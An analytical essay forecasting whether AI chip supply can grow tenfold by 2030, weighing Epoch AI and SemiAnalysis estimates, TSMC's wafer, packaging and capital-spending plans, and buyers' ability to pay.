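An earlier estimate, still in circulation, comes from Epoch AI, which in January 2026 put growth at 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The two estimates are comparable because both are trends in quarterly sales measured in H100e (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*), but the earlier one starts in 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023. The newer, lower rate is a better starting point for a forecast because that surge is unlikely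 to recur. In 2023 Nvidia was replacing the A100 with a chip about three times as fast just as demand took off.

Epoch AI finds some sign that growth has slowed a little further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Computing power tends to jump when a new generation arrives, so a period that ends just before a launch can make growth look slower than it is. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

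When sales of computing power have grown at a steady rate for several years, the total stock grows at about the same rate, so Li's estimate that the stock rose 2.6-fold in the year to about September 2026 is consistent with sales still growing around 2.5-fold. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both use Epoch AI's sales data.

### More wafers, or more computing power from each wafer

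Factories have to supply more wafers, but they don't have to supply the whole increase in computing power:

Growth in H100e = growth in wafers × growth in H100e per wafer

If H100e sales grow 2.5-fold a year and demand for accelerator wafers grows 1.82-fold, each wafer must provide about 1.37 times as much computing power as a year earlier. This estimate is only approximate because it compares sales since 2024 with wafer demand from 2022 to 2026.

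Nvidia's sales show that computing power can grow much faster than the number of dies. The A100 and H100 each have one large logic die, so the chips Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2022 used about 221,000 dies. The 541,000 B300s it sold in the third quarter of 2025 each have two dies of similar size, or about 1.08 million in total. The number of dies rose nearly fivefold while computing power rose about 18-fold, so each die provided 3.7 times as much computing power as three years earlier.

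Most of that gain came from replacing the A100 with the H100, which has about 3.2 times the rated 8-bit speed. From the H100 to the B300, computing power per die rose by only about 25%. Their sales peaked about two years apart, so this is about 12% a year, much less than the 37% that the split above implies.

If every designer's dies had improved as slowly as Nvidia's, output of accelerator wafers would have had to grow about 2.2-fold a year to produce 2.5-fold growth in H100e. Wafer output may have grown faster since 2024 than its four-year average. Other designers may also have improved their chips faster than Nvidia did, and better yields would have produced more working dies per wafer. The published figures do not show how much each factor contributed.

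Google's TPUs are a recent example of computing power growing faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the average TPU Broadcom shipped was about a fifth more powerful in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of a new version, the TPU 8i, in the third quarter, which may account for some of the gain per chip.

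The TPUs shipped that quarter provide 2 million H100e, equal to more than half of the TPU computing power Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. But a single quarter is a poor basis for an annual rate. The number of TPUs shipped rose by 65% that quarter, and if it kept rising that fast, it would grow more than sevenfold in a year, far more than TSMC plans to expand.

Chip counts can also be a misleading measure of how much silicon the industry needs. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* cites an earlier Epoch AI study, which found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5-fold a year while the number of chips in them had grown 1.6-fold. Performance per chip therefore grew about 1.6-fold a year. Some of that gain can come from putting more silicon in each package, so the number of wafers may have grown faster than the number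 of chips.

### How long a tenfold increase takes

The time needed at a constant rate is:

Years to a tenfold increase = log 10 ÷ log (1 + yearly growth rate)

The table below applies this to the rates above, taking the middle of the range where TSMC gives only an approximate percentage.

| Measure | Growth a year | Years to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's total revenue, forecast for 2024–2029 | 25% | 10.3 |
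| Low end of the common figure | 30% | 8.8 |
| Accelerator revenue, forecast during 2025 | 45% | 6.2 |
| Accelerator revenue, forecast in January 2026 | 57% | 5.1 |
| High end of the common figure | 60% | 4.9 |
| Accelerator wafer demand, 2022–2026 | 82% | 3.8 |
| H100e sold, since 2024 | 150% | 2.5 |

The annual growth needed for a tenfold increase by the end of 2030 depends on the starting year. Output must grow 58% a year from the end of 2025, or 78% a year from the end of 2026.

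A later baseline also raises the target. If designers sell 2.5 times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025, output for 2026 will be about 33 million H100e, and ten times that is about 325 million. By the end of 2025, designers were selling about 4 million H100e a quarter, or 16 million a year. Ten times that rate would be 160 million a year, compared with 130 million for ten times the 2025 total. The 2025 total is the firmest baseline because it covers a full year for which a detailed count exists.

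If the tenfold increase is measured from 2025, much of it may already have happened. If output grows 2.5-fold in 2026, it will need to grow only another fourfold, or 41% a year, to reach 130 million H100e by 2030. Output could reach that level even if growth slowed every year. For example, increases of 150% in 2026, 80% in 2027, 50% in 2028, 30% in 2029 and 20% in 2030 would multiply output by about 10.5.

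At the recent growth rate, output would reach the target much sooner, around the middle of 2028. If that rate continued to the end of 2030, output would be nearly a hundred times that of 2025. The rate seems unlikely to last that long, since growth has already fallen from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, but a tenfold increase in computing power does not require it to.

A tenfold increase in wafers is a much harder target than a tenfold increase in computing power. The next table shows how many accelerator wafers TSMC would need to process in 2030 to supply ten times as many H100e as in 2025, at different rates of improvement in computing power per wafer.

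| Yearly gain in H100e per wafer | Wafers needed in 2030, compared with 2025 | Growth in wafers a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 58% |
| 15% | 5 times | 38% |
| 25% | 3.3 times | 27% |
| 37% | 2.1 times | 16% |

If Nvidia continued to gain about 12% a year, as it did between the H100 and the B300, the required increase would be nearly sixfold. A large improvement with Rubin or its successors, like the one the H100 brought, could lower that considerably. Better chips would reduce packaging and memory requirements less, because newer packages are larger and hold more HBM.

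## The case that a tenfold increase by 2030 is feasible

With better chips, TSMC might need only three to six times as many accelerator wafers to supply ten times the computing power. People who think this is achievable point out that the four largest designers of AI chips took only about 12% of the world's leading-edge production in 2025. These designers can outbid the makers of phones, PCs and networking chips for much of the rest, so accelerator output could rise quickly on existing production lines while TSMC builds new ones.

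Epoch AI set out the most detailed model behind this view in August 2024, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* Epoch examined whether the computing power used to train the largest AI models could keep growing fourfold a year, given four possible limits: electricity, chips, training data and communication delays between chips. It concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Epoch expected electricity to limit developers first, followed by chip manufacturing.

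### Epoch AI's 2024 model

Epoch first estimated that accelerator production would grow 30% to 100% a year. At the time, TSMC forecast that demand for AI servers would grow 50% a year for five years. Some of that growth would come from higher prices, so Epoch estimated that the number of chips would grow about 35% a year. AMD's forecast implied about 60%. TSMC intended to expand its CoWoS packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, after recent expansions of 30% to 100% a year, and one analyst firm expected the volume of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to grow 45% a year.

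Epoch then checked whether there would be enough wafers. It estimated that TSMC was processing between 100,000 and 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month and that this would grow 5% to 20% a year, for a total of 10 million to 37 million wafers by 2030. These growth rates were fairly cautious. TSMC had expanded its total wafer capacity by 8% a year from 2014 to 2023 while its capital spending rose 15% a year. Epoch calculated that if TSMC raised capital spending by 50% a year, to match the expected growth in AI servers, capacity could grow 27% a year.

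Epoch assumed about 20% of the leading-edge wafers would go to data-centre GPUs. A wafer yields about 28 working H100 dies, so that share would be enough for roughly 56 million to 207 million dies of the same size. In Epoch's model, new chips would also get 44% faster each year.

Finally, Epoch estimated how many of these chips one developer could use for a single training run. It estimated that the best-supplied company would own about a third of the world's stock and use 80% of its chips for training, or 26% of the total. The median estimate for one training run was 100 million H100e, with an 80% interval of 20 million to 400 million. The interval was wide mainly because Epoch was unsure how fast packaging and HBM production would grow.

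The figure of 100 million covers only part of the world's stock. If that part is 26%, the world would have about 385 million H100e by 2030. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need fewer than 20 million H100e, so the median supply was at least five times what the existing trend in training required.

The median would also be enough for a tenfold increase in output. To get from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 385 million at the end of 2030, the stock would have to grow about 81% a year. The industry would then add some 170 million H100e in 2030 alone, 13 times as many as in 2025. The low end of the interval implies a world stock of only about 77 million, which the industry could reach by 2030 without making more accelerators a year than it did in 2025. Epoch's model therefore made a tenfold increase likely but far from certain.

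Epoch also calculated an upper bound by assuming that wafers were the only limit and that TSMC used all of its capacity at 5 nm and below to make GPUs from 2024 until 2030. This raised the largest possible training run by up to a factor of ten, to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ operations. Nobody expects TSMC to make only GPUs at these nodes, since that would leave no leading-edge wafers for phones or PCs, and packaging and memory would have to expand enough to use all the extra dies.

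### The model's record in 2025 and 2026

Two years of data are now available to test the forecast, and so far Epoch's main estimates have held up well.

| | Epoch AI in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power made each year | 1.9- to 2.9-fold | 2.7-fold in 2025 |
| Growth in CoWoS capacity | 30% to 100% a year | About 100% in 2025 |
| Tightest supplies | Packaging and HBM | Packaging until early 2025, then HBM |
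| AI's share of leading-edge wafers | About 20% over the whole period | About 12% in 2025 |

The range in the first row combines Epoch's figures for growth in production and in chip speed, which rises 44% a year. The CoWoS outcome is the growth from a projected 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to the 65,000 to 75,000 that TSMC could process a year later. Packaging capacity therefore grew faster than the 60% a year TSMC had planned.

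Epoch also correctly predicted which supplies would be tightest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. HBM then became the main bottleneck as designers moved to chips with more memory and US export controls cut off Chinese buyers. TSMC's leading-edge lines were busy throughout, but accelerator designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers.

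The stock of accelerators is also growing faster than the median forecast requires. If the world had about 40 million H100e in September 2026, the stock would need to grow roughly 70% a year to reach the median forecast of 385 million by the end of 2030. It has recently been growing 160% a year. At that rate, it would pass 77 million, the low end of the forecast, by the middle of 2027.

The model seems less accurate about how the industry achieved this growth. Epoch expected new chips to be 44% faster every year, but Nvidia's recent gain per die was only about 12% a year. If other designers' dies improved as slowly, the industry must have reached the predicted computing power by increasing die production faster than the top of Epoch's range.

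That makes the record less reassuring about 2030, because faster chips reduce the number of wafers needed, while extra dies use up the spare capacity that the optimistic case depends on.

### Two forecasts from 2025

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates existing trends unless there is a clear reason for them to stop. It projects that the world's installed AI computing power will keep growing 2.3-fold a year, which would produce a tenfold increase in less than three years. By 2030, Nvidia's chips alone would perform 2.6 × 10²³ operations per second, equivalent to about 260 million H100s at 16-bit precision. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold the equivalent of just over 13 million H100s.

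Epoch gives several reasons to expect the trend to continue. Companies were already building the next generation of large AI clusters. Epoch also cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that AI hardware could still improve at least 50-fold. Funding could be available too, because developers' revenues had been growing about threefold a year. If that growth continued, revenues would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, comparable to the cost of the largest clusters. Epoch considers investment the greatest uncertainty, but it also lists a chip shortage among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

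Growth since then has been faster than 2.3-fold a year. But the hardware section of *AI in 2030* doesn't estimate how many wafers, packages or memory stacks the trend would require. It is good evidence that demand could support a tenfold increase and much weaker evidence that factories could supply it.

Romeo Dean does examine the factories in *Compute Forecast* (2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly. He projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. That is 2.25-fold growth a year, with chips improving 1.35-fold and production growing 1.65-fold.

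Dean expected packaging and HBM to determine how fast production could grow. Dean assumed that suppliers of both would double their capacity each year but lose some of the gain because newer products are harder to make. HBM makers, for example, were moving from stacks of eight memory chips to stacks of 12 and 16.

Dean's estimates suggest that wafer supply would not limit accelerator production before 2028. Dean estimated that accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm capacity in 2023, when those lines sometimes ran only 70% full. Even if accelerator production doubled every year, Dean expected it to take no more than about 40% of the capacity by 2027. Four doublings from 3% would actually take 48% of 2023 capacity, but if capacity grew 15% a year, as Dean expected, the share would be about 27%.

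So far the industry has matched or beaten this forecast. Dean projected output of 11 million H100e in 2025 and a stock of 18 million by the end of the year. The actual figures were about 13 million and 20 million. Dean projected a stock of 40 million by the end of 2026, which the world had probably reached by September.

Dean forecast that output would rise from 25 million H100e in 2026 to 60 million in 2027. After that, Dean expected a shortage of wafers to slow the growth of chip production from 65% to about 25% a year. Even so, if chips kept improving 35% a year, output would reach about 170 million H100e in 2029, or 13 times the actual figure for 2025. The area of silicon produced would be only a little over four times that of 2025. Output could therefore grow tenfold even if growth in wafer supply slowed sharply, provided that each unit of silicon became much more powerful.

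Dean also expected the two or three largest developers each to be using 15% to 20% of the world's chips by the end of 2027, up from 5% to 10% in early 2025. The leader's computing power would therefore grow about 3.4-fold a year, faster than the world's total. This forecast also looks reasonable so far. Dean estimated that OpenAI used about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2024, and a year later it was probably using about 11% of the chips in service.

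Chip supply kept up with the *AI 2027* scenario, but AI progress as a whole did not. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with events and estimated that AI had progressed at roughly 58% to 66% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). The group now expects growth in training compute to slow, which could eventually reduce demand for new chips.

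### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of scientific evidence for policymakers, concludes that limits on chip production are "significant" but unlikely to slow the current growth of the largest models before 2030, as long as investment continues. A chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, and component shortages sometimes cause delays. But in the near term, the biggest AI companies can keep growing by obtaining a larger share of existing chips.

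The *International AI Safety Report* provides only partly independent support, because its conclusion relies heavily on Epoch's 2024 work. It uses the same range, 10% to 40%, for the share of the world's stock of AI chips that one company might own. It suggests that chip production could support training runs 100,000 times as large as GPT-4's, while Epoch's median for chips was about 45,000 times.

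The conclusion is also narrower than a forecast of world output, because a leading developer could train much larger models for several years by taking chips that would have gone to others, even if factories expanded slowly. The *International AI Safety Report* is more cautious about chip manufacturing itself. It lists whether production can keep pace with AI as a gap in the evidence, and in one of its four plausible scenarios for 2030, shortages of hardware and energy slow progress.

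### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

Epoch's models and Dean's forecast both rely on AI having used a small share of leading-edge wafers. TSMC can make phone processors and AI dies on the same production lines, so it can move capacity from one to the other much faster than it can build a factory. The high profit margins on AI chips also let Nvidia pay more for wafers than Apple or Qualcomm can.

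According to Epoch AI, Apple took about 90% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2023. Epoch thought AI chips could plausibly dominate the leading-edge nodes in the same way, but left this possibility out of its main forecast.

The wafers available for AI depend on both total supply and AI's share of it:

Growth in AI wafers = growth in all leading-edge wafers × growth in AI's share

The next table uses this relation to show what share AI would need in 2030, starting from 12% in 2025. The two columns on the right use the lowest and highest growth rates for leading-edge wafers in Epoch's 2024 model.

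| Yearly gain in H100e per wafer | AI wafers needed in 2030, compared with 2025 | AI's share if supply grows 5% a year | AI's share if supply grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 94% | 48% |
| 15% | 5 times | 47% | 24% |
| 25% | 3.3 times | 31% | 16% |

If each wafer provides 15% more computing power every year, AI would need between a quarter and a half of the world's leading-edge wafers to reach a tenfold increase. With that improvement, phone and PC makers would lose a lot of capacity if construction were slow, but would still have more than half of the total. AI would need almost all the wafers only if construction were slow and chips did not improve.

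Phone makers may also give up some wafers without being outbid. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis's finding that higher memory prices have weakened demand for smartphones. TSMC can use the freed capacity for accelerators.

### A reserve that TSMC can use only once

The obvious objection is that shifting wafers to AI can increase supply only so far. Raising AI's share of TSMC's leading-edge wafers from 12% to 100% would multiply its supply about eightfold. After that, it could grow only as fast as leading-edge capacity.

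By Epoch's figures, exponential growth could quickly use up the reserve. The 2 million H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024 needed only about 71,000 wafers, or 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity. If wafer demand grew 60% a year, it would reach 1.2 million in 2030. If it doubled every year, it would reach 4.6 million, more than twice TSMC's combined annual output of 5 nm and 3 nm wafers in early 2024.

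This would be a decisive objection to endless growth, but a tenfold increase is a fixed target, and TSMC needs the reserve only until enough new factories open. Dean's forecast shows that output can pass the target even if growth in chip production drops to 25% a year after 2027. The reserve needn't provide the whole increase either, because better chips and new production lines would contribute throughout.

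Timing is the harder problem, because AI is taking over the newest production lines faster than the 2024 model assumed. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI accounts for just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will reach 86% in 2027. It calculates that moving a quarter of the smartphone industry's 3 nm wafers to AI would supply dies for another 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7s, or about 3.4 million H100e. Moving all of them would add about 14 million H100e, which is roughly what the industry made in 2025 but only about a tenth of the 130 million a year needed for a tenfold increase.

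Phones and PCs also use other leading-edge nodes, so some capacity remains outside the 3 nm lines. But designers are moving their newest accelerators to 3 nm, and they would have to design a chip for another node to use its spare capacity.

Packaging has little capacity left to shift to AI, which already used over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. The best reason for optimism about packaging is that TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity that year. Memory makers, however, can convert some production from ordinary memory to HBM, and much of the growth in HBM in 2024 came from such conversions.

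If SemiAnalysis is right about 2027, most additional 3 nm wafers for AI from 2028 onwards will have to come from new capacity. A factory usually takes three to five years to build, so one that opens in 2028 must have been under construction by about 2025. The optimistic case therefore depends heavily on how much capacity TSMC had begun to build before it raised its AI forecasts in 2026.

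## The case that supply will fall short

People who expect a shortage think TSMC started building far too little new capacity. Its capital expenditure, the money it spends on buildings and equipment, fell in 2023 and again in 2024, to $29.8 billion, even though demand for AI chips took off after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They blame TSMC's caution for the present shortage and think the company still has good commercial reasons to be cautious. If it stays cautious, it could run out of wafers to divert from phones and PCs before enough new factories open.

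### The silicon shortage

In March 2026 SemiAnalysis argued in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) that chips themselves had become the main limit on AI. Other shortages had held the industry back since 2022, notably in CoWoS packaging and in electricity for data centres. By early 2026, SemiAnalysis argued, hyperscalers would have spent even more if they could have found enough advanced logic and memory chips. It asked every neocloud it knew for a small cluster and found that other customers had already taken everything. Rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which were almost two generations old.

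Chiam and colleagues attribute much of the shortage to timing. Phones and PCs had been the main users of TSMC's 3 nm process, N3, but in 2026 the big accelerator families converged on it. Nvidia moved to N3 with Rubin and Amazon with Trainium3, while Google and AMD had done so slightly earlier. The general-purpose processors and networking chips in Nvidia's new racks also use N3. TSMC was not ready for all these orders because its annual capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

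TSMC can't solve this quickly by buying more machines, because it has run short of cleanroom space, the dust-free halls that house them. It must build more space before it can install anything. Chiam and colleagues expected supply to stay below demand for two years, so a customer that wanted more wafers would have to take them from another customer. They thought packaging was becoming less of a problem, partly because TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it cannot make.

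TSMC's statements mostly support this account. In July an analyst suggested that demand for chips at 3 nm and below exceeded what TSMC could supply by 30% to 50%. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, would not give a number but called the gap "very big". In October he said demand was "still far above our capability today to supply", according to ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026).

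The claim about packaging has held up less well, since Wei said in July that packaging was still holding back TSMC's customers. In June, he also described a much broader shortage. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes him saying that supply "restrictions are everywhere", including in chipmaking equipment, whose manufacturers were short of components. But Wei expected the supply chain to reach a balance eventually.

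Accelerators could remain in short supply even if production grew tenfold. If buyers in 2030 wanted fifteen times as many as the industry made in 2025, a tenfold increase would leave a third of the demand unmet. Pessimists therefore need a reason other than a shortage to think that TSMC will keep building too slowly to increase production tenfold.

### Why TSMC might choose to build too little

The technology analyst Ben Thompson offers such a reason in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, written soon after TSMC's January 2026 results. Nearly all of a foundry's costs come from its plants and machines. These costs continue even if orders stop, because the company still has to write off what it paid for the equipment, so a foundry that builds too much can lose a great deal of money.

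If TSMC builds too little, it misses out on some profit, but its customers lose much more. A cloud company without enough chips has to turn away business, and TSMC doesn't bear that loss. Thompson argues that without a strong rival to take those customers, it is rational for TSMC to build less than they need. In January Wei told analysts that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be "a big disaster" for TSMC.

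A simple calculation shows how this works. A company should build a plant only if its expected profit is greater than its expected loss, which gives:

Minimum chance of use = loss if idle ÷ (loss if idle + profit if used)

Suppose a new plant would earn TSMC $1 billion if customers used it and lose TSMC $1 billion if it stood idle. TSMC should build it only if the chance of use is above 50%. But if the chips would also earn TSMC's customers $3 billion, the plant is worth building for the industry at any chance above 20%. TSMC would sensibly reject a plant with a 40% chance of use, even though the industry would be better off with it.

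TSMC's actual profits make the argument look weaker. Its gross margin was about 66% in the third quarter of 2026, so manufacturing costs were about $34 of every $100 in sales. If a new plant earned the same margin and all its costs continued while it was idle, TSMC would need only about a one-in-three chance of using it. New plants earn lower margins at first, though, especially outside Taiwan.

A glut would also push down the price of wafers from all of TSMC's existing plants. This gives any dominant supplier a reason to hold back, but there is little sign TSMC is restricting output to raise prices. In July Wei ruled out raising prices four- or fivefold, saying customers could not survive it. S&P Global (2026) reports that TSMC's average wafer prices in the second quarter were lower than analysts expected. Fear of idle plants seems a better explanation for TSMC's caution.

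Thompson thinks only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC take more risk. But adapting a chip to another company's process takes years, and the resulting chip may be worse. Customers have nevertheless begun to look elsewhere. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won work on two Tesla chips, which it shares with TSMC, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Intel has the US government's support.

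TSMC has given different accounts of how much competition influences its decisions. In the April *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company planned its capacity around customers' demand and not because of competitors. In July he said TSMC considered the competition every time it thought about business. Wei says it takes about five years to go from choosing a foundry's technology to high-volume production, so rivals probably can't add much to the supply of leading accelerators by 2030. But the threat of losing customers to them could lead TSMC to expand capacity well before then.

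### Longer lead times

Investors may also slow down because large projects take so long to pay off. Epoch AI, which made this argument using figures from mid-2025, expects investors to increase spending in stages and check the returns from each stage before paying for the next. Larger stages require things that take longer to build, so investors have to wait longer to see the returns.

| What a developer needs | Value of its computing power | Lead time |
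|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time, although it also mentions eight months. It estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power and was expanding it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035. This roughly five-year delay is much longer than the one or two years added to each project because the delays accumulate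 from one stage to the next.

So far, spending has accelerated instead. OpenAI expected to spend about three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025. Investors evidently did not wait for full results before committing more money. Epoch AI acknowledged that investors might find earlier signs of success, and that determined companies could build faster. xAI, for example, completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects typically take one to two years.

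Chip factories are harder to speed up. Wei says a new factory takes two to three years to build and then one to two more years to reach full production. So a factory that TSMC approves at the end of 2026 would reach full production between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. TSMC will have to make most of its decisions about 2030 by the end of 2027, before it can know how strong demand will be.

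### What TSMC is spending

TSMC has greatly increased its investment since 2024. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion that year. In July it raised the budget to $60–64 billion, whereas analysts had expected only $53.6 billion, according to S&P Global. In October it raised its sales forecast but left the budget unchanged, Focus Taiwan reported.

| Year | Capital spending | Share of revenue |
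|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | 34% |
| 2026 (budget) | $60–64 billion | 34–36% |

The midpoint of the 2026 budget is 52% above TSMC's 2025 spending and about twice its 2024 spending. Epoch AI's 2024 model suggests that increases of about this size every year would let TSMC expand its capacity by roughly a quarter a year. If wafers also continued to shift from phones and PCs to AI, modest improvements in chips would then be enough for a tenfold increase in computing power. But some of the extra money is paying for higher prices. Wei named inflation in equipment prices as the second reason for July's budget increase, after demand.

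TSMC also used to stop adding capacity to a node once it had reached its target, but it is now building more N3 plants. 张 reports in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the October call, that TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction. It plans 13 in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. On the same call, TSMC announced another N3 plant in Tainan, Taiwan, which should begin volume production in the first half of 2028.

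Even so, capital spending as a share of revenue has barely changed in the table, which suggests that TSMC is increasing investment in line with its sales rather than building far ahead of them. In April its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors not to expect a sudden rise in that share.

TSMC could afford to spend much more. In the first nine months of 2026 its operations generated about NT$2.4 trillion in cash, and it put about NT$1.3 trillion of that into capital spending, or 54%, compared with about 57% in 2025. At the end of September it held $126 billion in cash and securities, roughly twice its capital budget for the year. These figures are the best evidence for Thompson's argument, because a company certain of future demand would have little reason to hold so much back.

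Shortages of equipment and cleanroom space are another possible explanation. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, but by October it described equipment supply as tight. It spent $15.7 billion in the second quarter and $13.8 billion in the third, bringing its total since January to $40.6 billion. It would need to spend more than $19 billion in the fourth quarter to reach even the low end of its budget. If it falls short, late deliveries could be as much the reason as caution.

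TSMC's longer-term promises are less informative. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion, to build at least four more factories for chips and packaging. Wei gave no dates and said the schedule would depend on the market, so TSMC can slow down if demand weakens.

The company also says it will spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years. It could do that and still cut spending sharply after 2026, because the three-year total would be about $144 billion even if spending fell back to the 2025 level in both 2027 and 2028. Analysts expect spending to keep rising, however. For 2027, Bloomberg's average forecast is $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. These forecasts are roughly 20% to 45% above the midpoint of the 2026 budget.

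TSMC's new spending will do little to relieve the current shortage. Wei said in January that the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, but he expected capacity to increase significantly in 2028 and 2029. The case for a shortfall is therefore stronger for the next two years than for 2030.

### Whether buyers can keep paying

Output could also miss the target because customers run out of money. At the prices Epoch AI used for 2025, an Nvidia B300 cost about $17,000 per H100e and a Google TPUv7 about $5,200. Buying 130 million H100e a year would cost about $2.2 trillion at the B300's price or $680 billion at the TPU's. Better chips should reduce the cost per H100e by 2030, but buyers also have to pay for servers, buildings and electricity.

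Hyperscalers have paid for most of their AI investment from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before capital spending. Their capital spending was on course to exceed that amount in 2026. A company in this position has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares, so its chip orders start to depend on the confidence of lenders and investors.

The chip industry itself also finances some orders. In July an analyst pointed out to Wei that TSMC's direct customers were financing AI demand. When a chip designer invests in a company that then buys its chips, the designer is paying for part of its own sales. These orders are weaker evidence that people will pay enough for AI services to cover the cost of the chips. Wei said TSMC did not make such arrangements.

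To check that demand is real, TSMC talks to its customers' customers and has sent its own teams to inspect the construction and power supply of American data centres. It was satisfied with what they found. These inspections can show that a cloud company will be able to install its chips, but they reveal little about whether the chips will earn back their cost. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but told analysts that he could not rule out a dip before then.

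Even a short dip in investment could have lasting effects. TSMC increased its investment sharply in 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, then cut it in 2023 and 2024. Those cuts are part of the reason the industry was still short of chips in 2026. If lenders lost confidence in AI in 2027 and TSMC reduced its budget again, demand might recover within a year or two, but the factories needed for 2030 would be late.

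### Moving the risk to customers

Customers could also encourage TSMC to build more by agreeing to bear some of the cost of idle plants, although Thompson sees competition as the only remedy. Under a take-or-pay contract, a buyer reserves a certain number of wafers and pays for them even if it no longer wants them. If such a contract covered half of the $1 billion loss in the earlier example, TSMC would need only a 33% chance of using the plant to justify building it. It would therefore build the plant it had rejected, which had a 40% chance of being used.

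Much of the AI industry already relies on long-term contracts, in which developers commit to renting computing power for several years. This gives cloud companies and chip designers more confidence to place large orders. Chiam and colleagues say these commitments help accelerator designers win wafers that would otherwise go to phone makers, who can offer TSMC less growth.

TSMC would most need a contract's protection if AI spending collapsed, which is also when its customers would find it hardest to pay. Prepayment avoids this problem because TSMC would receive the money before it built the plant. TSMC has plenty of cash, so it would value the payment mainly as insurance. The risk would pass to the customer and, if the customer had borrowed the money, partly to its lenders.

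A customer could go further and pay for the whole factory. Elon Musk's companies plan to build a chip complex in Texas called Terafab, and TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the capacity. ABC News reports that Wei insists that TSMC run any plant it takes part in, while Musk says his companies will build and run the factory and TSMC could at most sublease part of it. Even if they agree, the project may come too late to help much by 2030. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects it to take five to ten years.

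## Advanced packaging: what ten times the output would take

TSMC can build packaging lines faster and more cheaply than chip factories, but it has few existing lines left to divert to AI. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers already used over 90% of its CoWoS capacity in 2025. Raising output therefore requires new lines, unless each packaged wafer provides more computing power. According to press reports, TSMC's plans for 2028 would give it about half the capacity needed to package ten times as many wafers as in 2025.

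### How CoWoS works

TSMC makes the interposers for several packages on one wafer. It then places tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the wafer, where thousands of solder bumps join them to the interposers' wiring. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, cuts the wafer into separate units, and mounts each unit on a substrate, which spreads the fine connections out to a spacing that a circuit board can handle.

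The older version of the process uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use a newer version, CoWoS-L, whose interposer is mostly resin, with small silicon bridges where neighbouring dies need dense wiring. This design makes larger interposers practical.

Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting the logic wafers takes one to four weeks before packaging can begin. TSMC said at its technology symposium in May 2026 that the yield of its largest CoWoS packages was 98%, according to the Taipei Times. Better yields can therefore add almost nothing to output, so growth has to come from new lines.

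### Why new lines take time

A packaging line needs specialised machines, including some that place dies to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Suppliers need at least seven to nine months to deliver them, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). TSMC must then install the machines, train technicians to run them and adjust the process until enough packages pass their tests.

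In July 2026 TSMC had still not decided how to divide its next machine orders among suppliers, who feared delivering late. A machine ordered in September 2026 would arrive between April and June 2027, leaving at least six months to bring it into production before the end of 2027. One ordered in April 2027 would probably not be in production by then.

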